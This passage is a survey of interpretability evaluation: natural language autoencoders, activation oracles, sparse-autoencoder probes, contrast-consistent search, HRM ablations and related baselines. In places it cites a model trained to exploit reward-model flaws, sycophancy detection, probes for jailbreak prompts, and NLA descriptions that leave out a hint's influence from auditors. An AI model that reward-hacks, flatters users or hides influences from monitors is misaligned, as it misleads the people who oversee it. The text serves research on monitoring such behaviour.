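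This confound also affects one of the more impressive NLA results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models and had learned to exploit those flaws. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the NLA's training text never mentioned it. But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so the name could have come from the verbalizer's weights rather than the activations. A good control would be to give the verbalizer activations from a model that was not trained on the documents.

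### One text, three answers

In other experiments, neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the answers. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four language models. Each copy learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They gave the three copies of a model identical prompts that contained none of these words, and used the original model's NLA to describe the copies' activations.

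The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer were the same in all three cases, so the difference must have come from the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues had already reported weaker evidence of this kind. On their version of PersonaQA, with shuffled details, the full oracle was about 14% accurate on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. The oracle had learned from the original model's activations and had never seen the invented facts.

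But fine-tuned models may be an unusually easy case. Training a model for one narrow behaviour can shift its activations in a constant direction, and oracles are good at detecting such shifts. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" steering vector to a model, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the sea and adventure, while a language model given the steered model's output detected nothing. The oracle certainly used the activations there, but ordinary reasoning may leave much fainter traces in them.

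*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) replies without relying on a fine-tuned target. It asks Qwen3-8B for hidden facts about a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text. The text must contain the clues, since the activations come from it, but the model seems to report them less readily when it reads the text directly. The comparison doesn't show how much the NLA's training contributed, because the text-only reader had no comparable training in describing texts.

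### A benchmark built around the confound

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to remove text inversion from training and evaluation. For training, a language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

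The paper's evaluation suite, AObench, includes a test like the one with the swimming pool, in which the same tokens appear in different contexts and the oracle's answers should differ. In other tasks, the oracle must predict what answer the model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, or whether the model is about to change its mind. On a scale where 0 is chance, the average score was 0.244 with the original training method, 0.310 with only the new questions added, and 0.435 with all of the paper's changes.

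Some of the earlier failures came from how researchers ran the tests. On one task about sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance level, because it answered "no" to almost everything. Its AUROC, which that bias doesn't affect, was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only 0.60 on a different sycophancy task, so the choice of metric can't explain all of their negative results. The number of activations also matters. When the oracle had to explain why a model was about to change its mind, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty, better than a text-only model.

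Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only version of the oracle early in the project. It performed about as well as the version that received activations, although they don't regard this single run as strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would still be useful for finding what a particular activation contains or for auditing a different model, but for monitoring it would be no better than reading the text.

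### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

A verbalizer can use the activations and still describe them wrongly. Withholding or swapping the activations cannot detect this, because a false description may also change with every activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that shows the difference between using activations and describing them correctly. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with an ordinary warm start and one using false descriptions of the texts that they had asked Claude to write. A language model then checked both NLAs' statements against 1,000 new texts.

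| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reached almost the same reconstruction accuracy as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. The experiment used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, and 64% of its claims about a text's theme and 24% of its claims about details held up. However, its FVE was lower, at 0.61.

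The reconstruction loss did affect the descriptions. In a related run, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 training steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and it took up space without helping reconstruction. The loss removes words that carry no information about the activation, but it may not remove false statements, since they can carry a lot of that information.

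### Why the loss permits false statements

Suppose a text is about the records of a Korean dynasty, and the verbalizer names a king the text never mentions. The claim is false, but a reconstructor can learn that this king's name usually goes with Korean history and use it to bring its output closer to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones.

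In the experiment with false descriptions, a few true details also helped. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to lie. The final paragraph of a description covers that word and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

Denamganaï proves a more general result. Take any NLA and a rule σ that replaces each text with a different one and can be undone, for example by swapping "dogs" and "bread" everywhere. Now let the verbalizer apply the rule and the reconstructor undo it:

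AV′(h) = σ(AV(h)) and AR′(z) = AR(σ⁻¹(z)), so AR′(AV′(h)) = AR(AV(h))

The new NLA produces the same reconstructions as before, but it describes a text about dogs as a text about bread. So no reconstruction score can show that a description is true in ordinary English. The warm start ties the words to their usual meanings, and the KL penalty keeps the verbalizer close to that start. If the starting descriptions are false, the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to false descriptions.

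The loss can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, which point right, left, up and down. If the reconstructor has to guess a vector of length 1 without a description, its expected squared error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so the expected error is still 2.

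Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation. Describing the activation as horizontal then helps the reconstructor remove the noise, which earns the verbalizer a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It doesn't check claims against the text either, so a false but useful claim can still earn a reward.

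### Unused, or used and described wrongly

Lek and colleagues' measurements show that the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models make false claims even though they use the activations. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. But a language model that read only these descriptions could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

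In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) draw the same distinction between a description that contains enough information to identify an activation and one that correctly explains what the activation does. Denamganaï measured identification and correctness separately. Language models and other automated monitors ranked candidate accounts of a conversation, on a scale where 0% matched their performance with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. With evidence from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, monitors scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account belonged to. A language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% at telling a true account from versions with one or two altered claims, while the same model scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

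Editing a description can provide evidence about the model's internal process. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 as it was about to complete a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits have a causal effect, but point out that the added vector may act much like a new instruction in the prompt. If so, the effect doesn't establish that "belief" was the right word for the state in the original description.

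An activation can also contain information that its description leaves out. Denamganaï gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to find out when the hint caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. So if a description doesn't mention a hint, an auditor can't conclude that the hint had no influence.

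## Comparing interpretability methods with simple baselines

An interpretability method can respond to what a model has learned and beat its random controls, yet still do no better than a much simpler method. To check for this, researchers run the method and a simple baseline on the same data, using a task with known answers. If the baseline does as well, the whole method is unnecessary for that task. Several teams ran such tests on SAEs in 2025, and most of the results were unfavourable to SAEs.

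### Probing with and without an SAE

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. All the probes use the activation of the language model Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The main baseline is logistic regression on that activation, and four other standard classifiers serve as further baselines. The SAE probes are logistic regressions on SAE latents computed from the same activation, using only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differs most between the two classes.

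An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. A probe trained on the latents could still work better than one trained on the activation. If one latent represents basketball, a probe that relies on it has few ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help most when examples are scarce, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test texts differ from the training texts.

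There are many SAEs to choose from, so reporting whichever does best on the test data would favour them by luck alone. The researchers instead picked the best method for each task on validation data, as a practitioner would, and then measured its test score. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because a method sometimes scores best on the validation data by chance. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score at any setting, although the practitioner picked them for up to 40 tasks. They also failed to beat logistic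 regression when some training labels were wrong.

On eight tasks with unfamiliar test texts, such as translations, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression, partly because it had picked up irrelevant latents. For example, when the task was to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents that differed most between classes responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant description raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another.

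### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result in 2025. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests, then tested them on prompts from different datasets with different jailbreaks, which are tricks to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful text, for example with a request to repeat it in capital letters.

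An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent could not fit the training set. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probe needed to generalize.

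This task could provide evidence against SAEs but hardly any in their favour, because no method can clearly beat a score of 0.999. The team had said before the results that coming close would also be a good sign, but the SAE probes mostly did not come close enough.

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They deprioritized basic SAE research but did not call SAEs useless. They also based this decision on other teams' negative results and on known flaws of SAEs, such as missing concepts.

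Sam Marks, who has used SAEs to trace circuits, argued that even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not produce probes that generalize better. He thought the probing experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, so a negative result would be evidence against interpretability more broadly, not SAEs in particular. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts.

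Marks's point holds for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the loss on reconstructed activations, because the probe on those activations could use every dimension. However, the loss is a modest 0.048, so most of the relevant information survived.

### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model to write about it. The tests covered two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts per layer. Every concept was the published description of one of the SAE's own latents, which should have given the SAE an advantage.

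The simplest baseline, difference of means, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. The dot product of the resulting vector with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the vector to the activations steers the model. This method requires labelled texts, so the researchers had another language model write 144 for each concept.

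For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating made the overall score zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5.

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
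| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer the model. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. Prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling the model being steered to include it.

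The two SAE rows differ only in how the researchers picked the latent. Picking it with the labelled texts raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAE often had a suitable latent, but it wasn't the one with the matching description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, scoring 0.914. The detection task was apparently easy enough to solve from vocabulary, so its results are weak evidence about which method reads a model's activations best.

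The methods differed much more clearly at steering than at detection, and choosing better latents did not improve steering. The linear probe is further evidence that good detection doesn't imply good steering. It was second-best at detection but worse than the SAEs at steering, perhaps because the model doesn't use the probe's direction.

### A partial rebuttal in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs because of how the latents were described. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. For example, a latent gets the label "baseball" if it is active on many words in posts tagged "baseball" and on few words elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and steered the larger Gemma model with them.

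For several forums, steering scored about as high as LoRA did in AxBench, roughly 0.6 on this model. A random sample of 100 latents with their published descriptions scored about as poorly as in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the selected latents came close to it when rated only on the concept, so the labels were mostly accurate descriptions of what the latents cause the model to write.

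The comparison with LoRA is weaker than the result for the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts seem to have been easier, because prompting scored higher on them than in AxBench. Some of the improvement also came from picking good latents rather than from better labels, since the chosen latents steered better than random ones even with the old published descriptions. The study shows that at least some SAE latents steer much better than SAEs did on average in AxBench, but a fair test against LoRA would have to use the same concepts for both methods.

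### A baseline with two handicaps

A weak baseline can cause the opposite error by making an unnecessary component look essential. Researchers who trace circuits, the small sets of parts behind a particular behaviour, have commonly used SAE latents as the parts, assuming that individual neurons would give much larger circuits. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that this apparent advantage of SAEs depended on two choices in the neuron baseline.

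Their task was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the model's preference for the correct verb, measured as a difference in logits. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and computed

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

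Suppose the full model's preference is 5, and it drops to 1 with everything replaced and to 4.6 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the circuit replaced. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

The first choice was whether to look for neurons before or after a feed-forward layer's output matrix. The layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by this matrix, which mixes the neurons together. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the result. Suppose only one neuron is active, with strength 3, and its column in the matrix is (1, −2, 1, 2). The layer's output is then (3, −6, 3, 6), so a circuit needs four coordinates to represent one neuron. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits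 became about 100 times smaller.

The second choice was how to rank the neurons by importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, is noisy in deep models. Replacing it with RelP, the variant of LRP described earlier, closed the remaining gap to SAEs trained on the same layers' outputs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this setup.

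The SAE was unnecessary in this comparison. Unlike neurons, an SAE has to be trained, and its reconstruction always misses part of the activation. The SAE did outperform the layer's output coordinates earlier, but some of that advantage may have come from undoing the mixing that the output matrix had introduced. Comparing the SAE only with those coordinates could not show this. Arora and colleagues point out that a well-known paper on cross-layer transcoders lacks the corresponding ablation, which would keep its tracing algorithm and replace the transcoder with neurons.

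Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and a small circuit is not necessarily readable, so the researchers also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which match the groups that earlier work found with transcoders in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Because the neurons were picked by hand, this is weaker evidence than the agreement result, but it suggests that neurons can be readable too.

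### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding, without labelled examples, what a language model "knows". Collin Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They hoped it would eventually show what a model takes to be true even on questions that people cannot answer. Its distinctive component is a loss function that describes properties that knowledge should have.

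The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. A linear probe with a sigmoid assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of

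[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, meaning probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence, since otherwise the probe could output 0.5 for everything. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this argument fails. Suppose h is any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter k, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore reaches a perfect loss of 0 while detecting only the letter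 k.

A second theorem covers probes that are not fully certain. For any probe, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions reverses the answers to those questions and leaves the consistency term unchanged. The confidence term can change because the original loss treats low and high probabilities differently, so the theorem uses a symmetric version of the loss.

Neither theorem guarantees that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training will find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added distracting features to real data. They appended "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In many of the 50 runs, the probe separated the two words perfectly, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic test, the prompt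 included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt, which the researchers acknowledge.)

### Principal components and random directions

The theorems show that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. Simple baselines can test how much the loss contributes when the method works. The most informative baseline applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the difference between each question's two activations. PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and the classifier answers each question according to the sign of its difference along that direction.

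CCS turns out to have the same kind of classifier. It answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5, which means that p⁺ > p⁻. Write the activations as a⁺ and a⁻, the probe's direction as θ and its bias as b. The sigmoid always increases, so the condition becomes

θ · a⁺ + b > θ · a⁻ + b, or θ · (a⁺ − a⁻) > 0

The bias cancels and can affect the answers only through training. CCS and PCA therefore differ only in how they choose the direction.

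Farquhar and colleagues cite a comparison in which PCA reached roughly 97% of CCS's accuracy in the original CCS experiments. In their own experiments, the two methods also agreed more often than independent classifiers of the same accuracy would. This agreement is weaker evidence, because two unrelated methods may agree by failing on the same hard questions.

PCA has no explicit consistency term, but a little algebra shows why it can find similar directions. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the two activations' scores along a direction, PCA looks for a large average of

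(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻

This is large when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which resembles the confidence and consistency that the special loss rewards. Much of the method's performance therefore comes from pairing the texts, and the special loss adds little once the pairs exist.

*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with untrained probes that had random directions. On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75% accuracy. The scoring rule raises their accuracy because CCS cannot tell which side of its direction means "true". Researchers pick the better of the two options afterwards, so a probe that gets 30% right counts as 70%. Guessing at 50% is therefore too weak a baseline. Training still mattered. One of the creators of CCS replied that going from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth, and doubted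 that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets.

Roger also found at least 20 mutually perpendicular directions that worked nearly as well as the first. For one model, forbidding the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%. By contrast, removing the difference between the average true and average false activations lowered accuracy to about 50%, so this simple supervised baseline captured information that CCS had missed.

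The CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. CCS could thus be accurate even when its loss was high, which is further evidence that the accuracy does not come from consistency.

Later work found other weaknesses in CCS. The original experiments used equal numbers of true and false answers, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unequal numbers can make CCS fail. Subtracting averages probably contributes. If truth shifts an activation by +1 or −1 along some direction, the variance left after subtracting the average is 1 when half the statements are true, but only 0.36 when 90% are, so other features stand out more. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds that CCS does not reliably reach good solutions on every dataset.

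In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), CCS was 67% accurate on school maths problems, 63% on questions about common misconceptions and 53% on judging which of two responses is better. A newer method that also uses no labels scored 77%, 91% and 68%. The CCS figures are the best over all layers and both choices of which side means "true", so 53% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

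### Finding what nobody looked for

All these comparisons test for concepts that a person chose in advance, such as harmful intent or truth. The main defence of SAEs is that they are meant for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. A linear probe cannot do this because it needs labelled examples of the concept. SAEs need no labels, so they might be useful for discovery even if they predict worse than the baselines on every task.

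The reply is sound in principle, and the DeepMind team's experience offers one example in its favor. While preparing their data, they noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probe also benefited from a problem they had found using the SAE. In this respect, the published comparison understates what SAEs can do.

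But discovery needs baselines as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by using an ordinary probe instead of an SAE and reading the texts to which it responded most strongly. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had searched hard for a strong baseline. Marks describes two similar cases from his own work. In one, an exercise on auditing a model, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. In the other, researchers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

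A blind contest would give better evidence that SAEs help with discovery. One group would plant several flaws in models or datasets, and other groups would look for them with equal time and computing power, some using SAEs and some using simple tools such as text search, clustering, ordinary probes and individual neurons. The score should count confirmed flaws, false leads and the computing power used to train the SAEs. The groups using SAEs would need to find flaws that the others miss, because a list of interesting latents doesn't show that SAEs were necessary.

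A commenter on the DeepMind results pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from a benchmark's, so an SAE could represent the model's concept faithfully and still score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark. The commenter suggested testing SAEs on the model's own behaviour instead, by predicting partway through a request whether the model will refuse it. If SAE latents predicted this better than a probe trained on the same examples, that would be evidence that the latents capture concepts the model uses.

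Marks expects only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from unanticipated discoveries. He puts more weight on cases where people already know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. The gender experiment was meant to be such a case. A harder version would use an unwanted cue that no list of words can capture, and test whether editing SAE latents removes it when deleting words does not.

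## Removing or replacing one part

When a method does beat its baselines, ablations can show which part produces the gain. For example, in June 2025 the lab Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The score was striking for a network with only 27 million parameters, and Sapient presented the network's brain-inspired architecture as the key to it. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its own ablations that August. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the architecture contributed little and that a less publicised loop around it contributed a lot.

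### HRM without its hierarchy

HRM has two modules. The slow module is meant to plan and the fast one to work out details, so the fast one runs several times for each run of the slow one. An outer loop around both modules lets the model start again from its internal state after each pass and refine its prediction, up to 16 times.

ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and kept the rest of the pipeline. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, and with only one outer loop the two models tied. The outer loop made a much larger difference. Going from one loop to two added 13 points, and eight loops doubled the one-loop score.

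The two models had the same number of parameters, but HRM used more compute because it runs its modules several times in every loop. This may explain part of its remaining lead. Only HRM's settings were tuned. Both differences favour HRM, so the hierarchy itself probably adds less than 5 points.

The outer loop matters mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 loops but limited to one at test time scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with only one loop. Researchers who had shortened the loop only at test time would therefore have underestimated its effect. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found a similar pattern in HRM's best-known successor, whose accuracy rose only from 38.25% after the first step of its recursion to 40.50% after the last.

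Part of the data processing was also unnecessary. Sapient had trained HRM on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with rotated grids or swapped colours, but ARC Prize got nearly the same score with 300.

### One network, one state

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into that successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). A single two-layer network replaces both modules and updates two states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate reasoning. With 7 million parameters, TRM reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize (2025) gave the paper first place in its paper awards. TRM also solved 87.4% of the very hard Sudokus in Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

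Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on these Sudokus suggest that some of HRM's parts reduced accuracy. Giving TRM two separate networks, as in HRM, lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. HRM also computes gradients for only the last two steps of each recursion, a shortcut that its developers justified with a theorem about fixed points. The theorem applies only if the recursion has reached a fixed point by then, which is unlikely after so few steps. With this shortcut, TRM's accuracy fell to 56.5%.

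The second state, however, seemed essential, because TRM solved only 71.9% of the puzzles with a single state. Other studies suggested that one state is enough. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and its state, and doubled the fast module from four layers to eight. The modified model did about as well as HRM on Sudoku and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM, while a transformer that made only one pass did far worse.

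In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, offered an explanation for the conflict. When they gave TRM a single state and changed nothing else, it overfitted, with an accuracy above 99% on the training puzzles but only 52.5–57.4% on new ones. They argue that the second state helps because it changes slowly and the model reads its answer only from there, which makes memorizing harder. Their own model, STRM, gets the same effect from one state s by updating each of its channels at a different rate a:

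s ← (1 − a) · s + a · (new output of the network)

A channel with a = 1 keeps only the latest output, while one with a = 1/49 averages dozens of outputs. STRM reads its answer from the slower half of the channels. With the same data, parameters and compute as TRM, it scored 3.8 points higher on Sudoku-Extreme and 8.4 points higher on another set of puzzles, and it tied on mazes. These tasks therefore don't require a separate second state, but STRM still has a slow path to the answer.

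A trained model can depend on a part that its design doesn't need. Rodrigues and Kang set the slow state to zero at every step in a trained HRM, and the share of correctly filled Sudoku cells fell by 19.3%. This shows that the trained model uses the slow state, but not that a model trained without it would do worse.

### Equal attention to every word

An older debate in language processing depended on the same distinction. Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers combined a recurrent network, which reads the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for every word, with an attention layer that computes a weighted average of these states. Researchers often treated the attention weights as an explanation, so a high weight on "terrible" would explain why a classifier had called a review negative. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020),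 Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in 2019 when they shuffled or replaced the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that the predictions often barely changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. In one experiment, they made all the attention weights equal and retrained the classifiers. The classifiers did about as well as before on news articles and on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. On recognizing diabetes from hospital records, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) fell from about 0.78 to 0.71. The first two tasks don't require learned weights, so they can't be used to test whether such weights explain anything. Learned weights do help on the diabetes task, but whether they explain anything there remains an open question.

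Equal weights can work because the recurrent network has already mixed information from the whole text into each hidden state, so even a plain average retains much of what the classifier needs. For the same reason, a high weight on the state for "terrible" may have little to do with that word. Tutek and Šnajder therefore added training terms that keep each hidden state close to its own word, such as a penalty on the squared distance between the two. They report that attention then becomes more credible as an explanation.

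### Random words as descriptions

CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, can classify photos without further training. The user writes a short text for each class and picks the class whose text best matches the photo. In 2022, Menon and Vondrick improved on this by asking a language model to describe each class. A tiger might get several texts that mention stripes, whiskers or sharp claws, and the class score is the average of their match scores. The method looked more accurate, and it also looked interpretable because users could see which descriptions matched the photo.

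Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling Around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of letters. On many datasets, accuracy rose about as much as it had with real descriptions. Much of the gain evidently came from averaging over varied texts, which makes the class score less sensitive to the wording of any one text. Deleting the descriptions would have hidden this, because accuracy would have dropped and the researchers could easily have attributed the drop to losing the descriptions' meaning.

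Despite this result, the meaning of descriptions can help classification. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues, 2024) followed up by selecting descriptions that separate a class from the classes CLIP most easily confuses it with, using a method designed to work independently of the averaging effect. The selected descriptions improved accuracy on seven datasets. However, a gain over plain class names is not enough to show that meaning helped.

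### Language models in forecasting

Several forecasting methods pass a series of numbers, such as hourly electricity use, through a pretrained language model, in the hope that what it learned about sequences of words carries over. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tried three changes to three of these methods. They removed the language model, replaced it with a single attention layer, or replaced it with a single transformer block. They trained each simplified version on the same data as the original.

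The forecasts mostly improved without the language model. Over 13 datasets and two measures of error, the simplified versions beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one method, and in 22 and 19 for the other two. Language models that started from random weights did no worse than pretrained ones. The language model was by far the largest and slowest part of these methods, so removing it also makes them much smaller and faster.

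Tan and colleagues' datasets contained only numbers, so their experiments don't test whether a large language model helps when a forecast depends on text as well. Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for that case, *Context is Key*, in which every forecast also requires information from a text, such as a notice that a machine will be shut for maintenance. Simply prompting a large language model with the text and the numbers did best on it.

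### What to put in a part's place

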